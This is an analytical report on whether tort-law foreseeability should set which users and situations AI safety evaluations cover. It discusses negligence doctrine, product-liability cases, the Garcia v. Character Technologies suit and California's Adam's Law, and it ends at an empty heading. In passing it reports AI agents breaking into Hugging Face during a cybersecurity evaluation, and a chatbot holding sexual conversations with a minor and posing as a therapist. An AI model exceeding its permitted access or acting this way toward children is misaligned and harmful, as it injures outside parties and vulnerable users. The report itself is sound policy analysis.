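# Using tort-law foreseeability to decide which people and situations AI evaluations must cover

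## Foreseeability in tort law and the scope of an AI evaluation

A tort is a civil wrong for which the person harmed can sue for compensation. *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009) traces the word to the Latin *tortus*, meaning twisted. Careless driving, a collapsing scaffold and a mislabelled medicine can all lead to tort claims, even if the two sides have no contract and have never met. Courts limit people's responsibility for the consequences of their acts, and one of the main limits is foreseeability, or whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm.

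People who test AI systems for safety also have to set limits. Users ask a general chatbot about homework, symptoms, grudges and tax returns, and no set of tests can cover every kind of person in every kind of situation. This report examines whether foreseeability, which courts use to limit liability, could help testers choose what to cover.

### What foreseeability does in a negligence claim

Tort law differs from place to place. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that each American state and each member state of the European Union makes its own. American lawyers use the Restatements, treatises in which the American Law Institute summarises tort concepts, as a guide. Restatements are not binding, but they are a good indication of what American courts will consider.

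Negligence is the tort that matters most for a maker who meant no harm. Justia's *Torts Cases Outline* lists four things that a person suing for negligence must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot, and a thirteen-year-old asks it how to clean a bathroom, mixes the products it recommends and breathes in the fumes. The child's lawyer must first show that the company owed the child a duty, which is an obligation to meet a certain standard of conduct for the protection of others. Breach is a failure to meet that standard. Causation is the link between that failure and the injury, and damages are the loss that a court can measure in money.

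Owen counts five elements because he splits causation into factual cause (whether the injury would have happened without the carelessness) and proximate cause (whether the injury is close enough to the carelessness for liability to be fair). He reports that most scholars agree that foreseeability matters significantly in duty, breach and proximate cause, though its role differs in each.

In breach, foreseeability helps determine how careful the defendant had to be. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) sets out the main factors in section 3 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, which are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Some judges express this weighing as a formula. The test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if the defendant did not foresee it. Owen illustrates this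 with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, in which a man built a hayrick close to his neighbour's cottages and the rick caught fire and burned them down. The court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, regardless of whether he had honestly followed his own poor judgment. By the same reasoning, courts treat a maker as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which is called constructive knowledge. This is probably the most important part of the doctrine for anyone choosing what to test, because a developer cannot shrink the set of foreseeable harms by choosing not to look for them.

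Proximate cause concerns the harm that actually occurred. Zipursky repeats a classic example in which a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent only because the child might fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Section 29 of the same Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so the claim for the injured foot fails. Yet Zipursky points out that a child dropping a gun is perfectly foreseeable. The foreseeability test and the section 29 test usually agree but give different results here, so an evaluator who borrows from tort law has to choose between them. A list of everything that could foreseeably go wrong with a chatbot would be longer than a list of the risks that make it careless to release one.

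Lawyers disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine duty. Courts have often used it to identify the people to whom a defendant owed care. The Third Restatement moves it from duty to breach, as Steenson (2023) describes. Judges decide duty and juries decide breach, and Zipursky explains the change as an attempt to stop judges from ending cases early by declaring an injury unforeseeable. Owen thinks the change is a mistake. The dispute matters less to an evaluator than to a trial lawyer, because under either arrangement someone will ask whether the developer should have had this kind of person in mind, whether that is a judge deciding for a whole class of people or a jury deciding for one person.

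A more troubling complaint is that foreseeability settles too little. Owen defends the concept but concedes that it offers so little guidance that scholars often revile it. He cites two cases about petrol cans and children. A Maryland court held in 1987 that the risk from a can without a childproof top was unforeseeable as a matter of law, because the label warned against storing the can in living areas. A Wisconsin court held in 1979 that "incurably curious" children might foreseeably taste the petrol, or pour it out while playing at filling stations. If the product were a chatbot whose terms of service exclude anyone under eighteen, the two decisions would point to opposite answers about whether to test it with children.

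### From the buyer to the passenger

Makers in the nineteenth century often had a simpler defence, because as a rule only the person who had bought from them could sue, a limit that lawyers call privity. New York's highest court removed this limit for dangerous products in 1916. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. One wheel was made of defective wood. Its spokes crumbled while MacPherson was in the car, and the collapse threw him out. According to the dissenting judge, MacPherson was travelling at eight miles an hour, and the wheel came from a reputable supplier that had sent Buick eighty thousand wheels with no earlier case of bad wood. Buick had not inspected the wheel, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

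Earlier New York decisions had let people who had no contract with the maker sue over a mislabeled poison, a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) drew a general rule from these decisions. A maker owes a duty of care to people other than the buyer, regardless of any contract, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made and the maker knows that those people will use it without testing it again. The danger must be "not merely possible, but probable".

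Cardozo inferred what Buick knew about the car's likely users from the product and the sale, not from a company memorandum about passengers. The car had seats for three, and the buyer was a dealer who bought cars to resell, which made him the one person almost certain not to use it. By the same reasoning, a developer's statement about its intended user would carry little weight in deciding whom an evaluation must cover if the system's design and marketing pointed to other people.

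Cardozo also refused to excuse Buick for trusting its supplier, because a maker of finished cars has to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". He left open whether makers of parts owed the public the same care. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) cites later authority that extends strict liability to component suppliers. She suggests that this liability could also apply to developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

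Sharkey writes that once the privity requirement was gone, a driver or even a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. Mass production then led to strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even after taking all reasonable care. Section 402A of the Second Restatement adopted this rule in 1965. Lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle of Coca-Cola explode. A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious.

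Most complaints about AI would concern design or warnings. Sharkey observes that the code running ChatGPT is the same on every computer, so a defect will seldom be limited to one copy. Testing before release makes sense for the same reason, since testing one copy of a model tests the design that every user will get.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under FindLaw's version of the consumer expectations test (*The 3rd Restatement of Torts*), a jury can find a design defective if the product did not perform as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended and reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and against safer alternatives. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) finds that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of risk-utility.

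Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), most of which appears in a course outline from NYU Law (2014), sets out a demanding form of the risk-utility test. A design is defective if the seller or another distributor could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The injured person therefore has to point to a better design, which for the homework chatbot might be a version that checks for dangerous mixtures before it recommends cleaning products. Sharkey says courts have not widely adopted this requirement, though most now apply some form of risk-utility. Other scholars count differently and find that a strong majority of states follow the requirement in ordinary design cases.

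The consumer expectations test covers foreseeable uses of a product, and the test in section 2(b) covers its foreseeable risks. A maker therefore cannot limit the inquiry under either test to intended users who use the product as intended.

### What an evaluation suite is and who chooses its scope

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard sets of data, tasks and measures for comparing models. In a simple case, the evaluator sends the model several hundred written requests for dangerous help and counts how often it complies. An evaluation suite is all the tests that a developer or outside body runs on an AI system to measure its safety. Its scope is the people, situations and harms that those tests cover. Developers often publish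 the results at release in a system card, which also reports the model's known risks.

Developers run many of the tests themselves or pay contractors to run them, and independent researchers run others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours independent evaluation partly because developers tend to come from groups and places very different from those that AI harms most. This difference is also relevant to foresight, because a team will probably find it easier to imagine harm to people like its own members.

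Evaluators share no common rule for setting the scope of an AI evaluation. Some start from a list of known hazards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors who receive non-public information from leading developers look mainly at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and at deception by the model. Others start from the tests available. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports more than 200 known AI safety evaluations, the vast majority of them for text, and notes that the frameworks needing the least effort rely on broad domains such as "toxicity". Such a broad category does not distinguish a child's conversation from an adult's. In describing its draft guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them useful where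 an organisation is short of time or expertise.

Regulation and commercial interests also shape much of what developers evaluate. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers in September 2025, and one of them said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets attention partly because it is easier to measure than other social impacts. The team also scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, for how much detail they gave on seven kinds of social impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers averaged 0.77 and the third parties 2.64. Those scores measure reporting, and a developer may have run tests that it never published. Ten interviews are also a small sample, but the reasons the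 interviewees gave have little to do with who is likely to get hurt.

Official guidance leaves the choice largely to the evaluator. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises NIST's draft as a set of voluntary practices in three stages, the first of which is to define objectives and select benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has a section on the same step. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft that helps organisations build tests around their own objectives instead of using a single set for everyone. This is sensible, but the resulting tests can only be as broad as the objectives the organisation chooses.

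### The proposal, in three versions

The proposal is that an evaluation suite should cover at least the people and uses that a court applying tort law would call reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the developer intended them. This is only a minimum, so tests for help with biological weapons stay in the suite whether or not a court would call that use foreseeable. Foreseeability fits this purpose fairly well, since Owen describes it as a matter of the kinds of harm, hazard and person involved, which are close to what defines a suite's scope.

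One objection to using foreseeability, stressed in *Acting with AI* (2026), is that a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce in reply to a new input. Some legal scholars answer that courts can ask about classes of failure, which can be foreseeable even when single instances are not. *Acting with AI* grants that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it leaves the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties. That gap is serious for courts, but evaluators do not divide fault, and they already test for classes of failure, such as dangerous medical advice to worried parents, without predicting the exact wording. General foreseeability may therefore serve evaluators better than it serves judges, provided the classes are not too broad. It is foreseeable that any chatbot will give someone bad advice, so a class that broad cannot help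 evaluators decide what to cover.

Supporters of the proposal could mean quite different things by it, and the evidence for one version may be no evidence for another.

Foreseeability could serve as a voluntary planning rule. Before writing any tests, a developer or outside evaluator would ask who will foreseeably use the system and how, then write tests to cover those people and uses. This requires no court or statute, only evidence that the question produces better lists of what to test than hazard catalogues and ready-made benchmarks do. A planner who cannot decide whether some group is foreseeable can include it by adding a few tests. The rule's weakness is that a developer who skips it faces no consequences.

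A legislature could also make reasonable foreseeability a statutory standard by writing it into a testing requirement, which a regulator would enforce before anyone is hurt. The interviewee who spoke of regulation forcing evaluations gives some reason to expect that this would change behaviour. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against technology-specific statutes in general, on the ground that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, while negligence and product liability law already supply the basic tools. Vagueness is also a bigger problem in a statute than in planning, because a developer facing a penalty needs to know in advance which list of people will satisfy the regulator. The petrol-can cases suggest that two reasonable officials could draw up different lists.

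Leaving a foreseeable group out of an evaluation is not by itself a tort, though the boldest version of the proposal treats the minimum as a legal duty that already exists. An injured person would still have to prove that reasonable care required the missing test, that the test would have led the developer to change something, and that the change would have prevented the injury. Product liability claims face a further obstacle because courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Sharkey contrasts a California state court, which held product liability unsuitable for social media platforms, with a federal court in the same state that treated several of their features as products. An ordinary negligence claim avoids that dispute but needs legal authority establishing that reasonable care includes testing.

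## Establishing whether tort law requires the developer to test

American courts provide some authority that reasonable care includes testing, but it is weaker than it first looks. Drug regulators review safety evidence before a medicine goes on sale, whereas a court ordinarily has no tort claim to decide until somebody is hurt. Sharkey describes tort law's effect on testing as an incentive, because a maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test adequately before launch. An evaluator's lawyer would want to know whether the law also makes testing a duty.

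### Borel and Valentine

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 until lung disease disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew handfuls of dust from his nostrils at the end of the day, and that he and his fellow workers believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. He died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against six manufacturers. Doctors had recognised the danger of asbestos dust by the mid-1930s, but no manufacturer had ever tested how its products affected the workers who used them.

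The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which includes keeping up with the science. It added that a manufacturer also has a duty to test and inspect its product. The research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and a manufacturer may not wait for others to report a danger. By that standard, the developer of a companion chatbot popular with teenagers would have to test more than the developer of a tool that reformats spreadsheets.

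The opinion also recounts two surveys of insulation workers that bear directly on the scope of testing. In the first, in 1945, researchers examined workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. These workers did use the product, but 95 per cent had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years to become diagnosable. The survey therefore missed the people in whom the harm appeared. The second, in 1965, covered 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. Among those with more than forty years' experience, over 90 per cent had abnormalities.

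The leading case on the other side is *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999), in which the California Court of Appeal held that a failure to test cannot support a claim by itself. Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975 and was diagnosed with lupus around 1976. The second of two juries to hear her claims found no negligence in design or manufacture, but voted nine to three that Baxter had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants. It then split eight to four on whether that negligence had injured her. The trial judge still entered judgment for Baxter, and the appeal court agreed.

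The court borrowed its reasoning from *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.*, a 1989 federal case about a contraceptive device. Under that reasoning, manufacturers have to test for dangers, and should change the product or warn people about any they find. If the design, manufacture and warnings are all adequate, the failure to test hasn't harmed anyone.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Fifth Circuit described the duty to test while upholding a verdict for failure to warn, so it did not have to decide whether Borel could have won on failure to test alone. Texas law governed his case, and later decisions under that law treat a testing claim as a form of failure to warn. Those decisions appear in a list by Bexis, a writer on the Drug and Device Law blog, of more than fifty decisions that reject a separate claim for failure to test. The list includes only decisions on that side,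 so its length does not show how evenly courts divide, but it does include decisions from the highest courts of Texas, Massachusetts, Iowa, Virginia and South Carolina. Most of these courts accept that makers should test, and object only to treating a failure to test as a wrong in itself.

Poor testing can still be evidence that a product is defective. Two of the decisions on the list, from Massachusetts and New Jersey, said it could help to show a defect, and upheld verdicts for injured people even though they rejected the separate claim. Sharkey quotes another court that required adequate testing as part of weighing a product's risks against its benefits. A developer that never tested its chatbot with children would have little evidence about the risks to them for that comparison.

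### Proving what a missing test would have changed

Suppose the company selling the homework chatbot never tested it with children who ask about household chores. The injured thirteen-year-old's lawyer has to show that the missing test would have exposed the dangerous advice, that a reasonable developer would then have fixed the chatbot or added a warning, and that the fix or warning would have kept this child from mixing the products.

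For an implant, the first step can be nearly impossible. Valentine argued that long-term testing would have revealed dangers that nobody could otherwise have known. The California Court of Appeal refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". With a chatbot, however, an expert can run the missing test after the accident, thousands of times if necessary, as long as the developer has kept the version the child used.

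The expert would also have to show that a reasonably sized test would have caught the problem. If the chatbot recommends the dangerous mixture in one of every fifty relevant conversations, a developer that ran 300 of them would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing it. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the developer can fairly say that the missing test would probably have found nothing. Both figures assume that the conversations are independent and resemble the child's. The number of conversations in a test suite therefore matters in court, as well as which people the suite covers.

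The second step depends on what the developer would have done with the result. Evidence that it had seen similar failures and released the product anyway would weaken the argument that one more test would have changed anything. But the lawyer could use the same evidence to argue that the developer knew of the danger and ignored it, which is a better case than one about missing tests.

A warning claim often fails at the last step. A warning prevents an injury only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and a thirteen-year-old might do neither. A design change, such as a check for dangerous mixtures, does not depend on the child's cooperation.

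In *Valentine*, the court charged Baxter with the best scientific and medical knowledge available, a form of constructive knowledge. In *Borel*, that knowledge was in medical journals that any manufacturer could read. This standard leaves a bigger problem for AI than it did for implants, because outsiders may know very little about a new model before release, when only the developer and a few invited testers can use it. A developer could argue that a danger specific to its model was not yet knowable to science. That argument is much weaker for dangers that researchers have already documented in similar models, so those are the dangers an evaluator can most safely call foreseeable.

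### Garcia and the status of a chatbot as a product

The cases on testing concern ropes, drugs, cars and cigarettes. The main question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was whether the same law covers a chatbot. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, so she had to assume the complaint was true.

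According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was fourteen and app stores rated it suitable for children of twelve and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and these conversations became romantic and sexual. He also talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His real therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

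The judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. On negligence, Garcia first argued that the company owed her son a duty because it controlled an app aimed at minors. The judge found no authority for that argument and relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes a duty to reduce that risk or take sufficient precautions, if they can control it. Florida therefore still uses foreseeability to decide duty, which the Third Restatement does not. A Florida appeal court held in 1991 that the duty to test is part of the duty to design with reasonable care, so a plaintiff there could argue that sufficient precautions include testing.

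In product liability cases, courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book led somebody to violence. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product when a pedestrian claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit them. The alleged fault was in the app, not in any idea it expressed. The judge applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product where Garcia complained of defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the absence of a filter for indecent content and the human mannerisms of its characters, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions within it.

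A typical safety test scores a model's words, which are the part of the system least likely to count as a product under this ruling. Few such tests would reveal that a twelve-year-old can get past the age screen. An evaluator who wants results that matter under the ruling would have to test the whole app, including its sign-up page, filters and reporting tools.

The distinction is also hard to maintain for a system that generates its own text. A chatbot's tendency to continue a sexual conversation with a user who says he is fourteen comes from choices in training and filtering, which look like design, but the tendency appears only in the chatbot's words. The judge wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could be read broadly enough to cover almost anything a chatbot produces, or so narrowly that it covers little more than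 the age check and the settings menu.

Commentators disagree about how much to infer from the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centred analysis from social media to AI systems. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. Goldman's caution seems right, because the decision came from one trial judge and concerned unproven allegations.

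### The defences

Strict liability applies to products, so developers can argue that they provide a service. Sharkey traces this distinction to judges' reluctance to impose strict liability on doctors, architects and other professionals who exercise judgment for a client. She quotes a California court that defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot that gives millions of people access to the same model does not fit that definition well. Sharkey would let courts apply product liability to any technology that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That rule would cover large chatbots, but it would leave small developers unsure whether it applied to them, because the meaning of "product" would depend on how much harm a technology can do. Legislatures can avoid the dispute by defining software as a product, as the European Union has done.

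Winning this point would not free a developer from the need to test, because an injured person could still sue for ordinary negligence.

Free speech is a more serious defence, because the defendants in *Garcia* argued that it barred every claim. They said that the chatbot's output is speech and that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. But the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She drew on an opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Barrett, which asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions about hateful posts to an AI tool.

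*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE filed a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its objection has some force, particularly against the inclusion of human mannerisms on the judge's list of design defects. The mannerisms in the complaint include stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which would count as dialogue in a novel. The objection is much weaker against the missing age check, since a company can ask users their age without changing what its characters write.

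A third defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it has protected websites from many claims over their users' posts. A plaintiff can argue that a chatbot's developer provides the replies itself, because its own model composes them. A company like Character Technologies might answer that users create many of the characters. Garcia anticipates this argument in the complaint, alleging that even when a user supplies a character's name and description, the character depends mainly on the company's programming and training data.

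Plaintiffs can also reply that they are suing over the company's design choices, not over anyone's messages. This distinction appears in a recommendation in a 2024 case against the dating app Grindr, where it was applied to Grindr's decision not to use age detection. The judge in *Garcia* quoted the recommendation when discussing products, but it is weak authority because the parties ended the case before the court adopted it. The defence would probably be strongest for an AI system that mainly retrieves and quotes other people's web pages.

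### Settlement, bankruptcy and the suits against OpenAI

*Garcia* will probably not produce a final answer to any of these questions. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to court filings reported in Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists *Garcia* among the cases. A settlement compensates the family, but the court does not decide whether the app was defective or whether better testing would have prevented the harm.

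Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits can't be treated as the only cause. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for the app was over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The sale still had to go before the bankruptcy court that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The case shows a limit of the incentive that Sharkey describes, because the threat of damages gives a company less reason to test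 if it could not pay them anyway.

OpenAI is a much larger defendant, and by January 2026 it already faced several suits over deaths, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a sixteen-year-old. Fortune (2026) reported that the company denied its product was responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had earlier filed a dozen complaints in California's state courts, many of which now form a single coordinated proceeding known as JCCP 5431. They filed four more on 14 October and expected those to join it. Because these plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives, they may have to prove every causal step from the missing test to the injury. That makes the proceeding a likely place for a court to consider how much testing a chatbot developer owes.

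State governments have mostly taken a different route. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges that the company marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of rushing out new models with insufficient safety testing, and of adding to a false appearance of safety by claiming age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app.

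Missing tests matter for a different reason in deception claims. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, a state can ask what evidence it had, and tests that did not cover teenagers are weak evidence. The state usually does not have to prove that one more test would have prevented a particular death, or that the chatbot is a product. But the claim depends on what the company said, so a developer with the same gaps in its testing could reduce its legal exposure by promising less, without making the chatbot safer for the teenagers who use it anyway.

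Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states' complaints cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That test harmed people who were not users of the product, so a developer planning a broader test suite also has to consider who could be hurt while it runs.

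## Checking what statutes and bills already require to be tested

A developer must comply with a testing statute even if it promises less, and the statute can apply before anyone is hurt. Several legislatures have written foreseeability into AI laws, which differ in whose safety a developer must consider, which uses and harms count, and who checks the work.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions. The developer of a homework chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and chats sociably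 should probably assume that the law applies.

From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18. It defines a child safety risk as a reasonably foreseeable risk of any of four harms to a child:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
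- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

For children, this comes close to making foreseeability a statutory minimum for testing. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the company's methods. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify not running other evaluations, which should discourage developers from testing only what existing benchmarks measure.

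The law gives much less guidance on which children to test for. The June draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) would have required companies to assess how risks differ across age groups and developmental stages, and to consider children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. The final version has none of these requirements. A company that tested only with simulated seventeen-year-olds could therefore argue that it had evaluated every harm on the list. By contrast, US regulations for children's products have long set different tests for different ages. The law requires representative samples of children and parents only when testing whether they can find and use the safety settings.

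A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the standard for psychological harm was nearly impossible to apply because children vary so much in development and resilience. The objection is a good one, because if a "reasonable child" is one in ordinary mental health, the standard leaves out the children most likely to be harmed. The legislature presumably meant to cover them, since the law also requires a crisis protocol for children at risk of suicide, but an evaluator would have to infer that.

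A bigger weakness is that companies must mitigate only the risks "identified in the risk assessment", so a company can reduce what it has to fix by looking for fewer risks. It would not have this advantage in a negligence case, where constructive knowledge includes risks it should have known about. A prosecutor could argue that an assessment with an obvious gap is not "comprehensive", as the law requires, and could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one.

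The duty to mitigate is also limited to risks to children. If a thirteen-year-old follows a chatbot's cleaning advice and the fumes injure his grandmother, her injury might count as a harm caused by the child's use, but the company would have no duty under this provision to reduce the risk to her.

### Determining age or protecting everyone

Under Adam's Law, companies can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children, such as limits on memory and session length. A company that determines ages and keeps children out does not need to do the risk assessment. It only has to publish a description of how it checks ages.

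According to Eichen and Leong, the developer of a chatbot in an app will mostly check age using a signal from the phone's operating system that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. In a web browser, where that signal may be missing, the developer must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Proposed state regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age or a restriction in the terms of service.

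For companion chatbots in California, this largely settles the disagreement between the two petrol-can cases. A company that only warns that children should stay away must still consider them, but a company with an effective age check need not. The age brackets would also let a developer compare how its chatbot treats a twelve-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, though the law does not require this.

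Some children will get past the age check, however. Parents set the age on a child's device, and a child can borrow an adult's. The law does not require the company to assess what happens to these children, but an evaluator following tort law would still ask whether their use was foreseeable.

The second option has a drafting problem. Most of the law applies only to a company that "allows child users once age has been determined". A company that protects everyone may never determine anyone's age, so it could argue that the risk assessment does not apply to it. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt chatbots that children can freely use from the law's main testing requirement.

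### The audits

Companies must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a companion chatbot if that is later. They must repeat it every two years, and also before releasing any substantial modification that they associate with greater risk to children in their own risk assessment. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character Technologies would almost certainly have been exempt, judging by the price its app sold for in bankruptcy.

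Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate law on AI auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that law completed its passage on 9 September, so the shorter version should apply if AB 1405 takes effect by the start of 2027. The shorter version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and that only registered auditors may carry out covered audits from that date. The first child safety audits are due the same day, so companies will have little time to choose a registered auditor if the state takes until the deadline to create the register.

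The auditor's report covers whether the company adopted and followed policies to comply with the law, and includes documents on how it tested its safeguards. The law does not require the auditor to rerun those tests or judge whether the company chose the right children and situations. TechNet, an industry group, argued during the bill's passage that external audits do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes than strong internal evaluation. That criticism would be fair if auditors only confirmed that a company had followed its own plan. An auditor who interpreted "comprehensive" strictly could do more. However, the state attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and the public sees only a high-level summary.

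### AB 1064 and the "foreseeably capable" test

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without professional supervision, and putting agreement with the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Newsom said he supported the bill's aim, but that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether.

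Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave the example of a question about losing weight. An answer that helps most people could encourage someone's eating disorder, and the chatbot would not know about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. The developer could foresee this happening to some user, so the bill might have required it to bar everyone under 18 from the chatbot.

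A developer would also have found it very hard to prove that a chatbot passed the bill's test. Suppose a developer runs 300 conversations with simulated teenagers and the chatbot never encourages self-harm. If those conversations resemble real ones, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a hundred. But a rate just below that would still produce almost ten thousand failures in a million similar conversations. More testing would lower this upper limit, but never to zero, and the bill did not set a rate below which a chatbot was no longer "foreseeably capable" of a given behaviour.

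Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviours, including expressing romantic interest in a child and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. A developer can show what measures it took and how well they worked, even if it cannot show that the chatbot will never fail. Foreseeability therefore gives an evaluator a reason to include a test, but does not set the standard for passing it.

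### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

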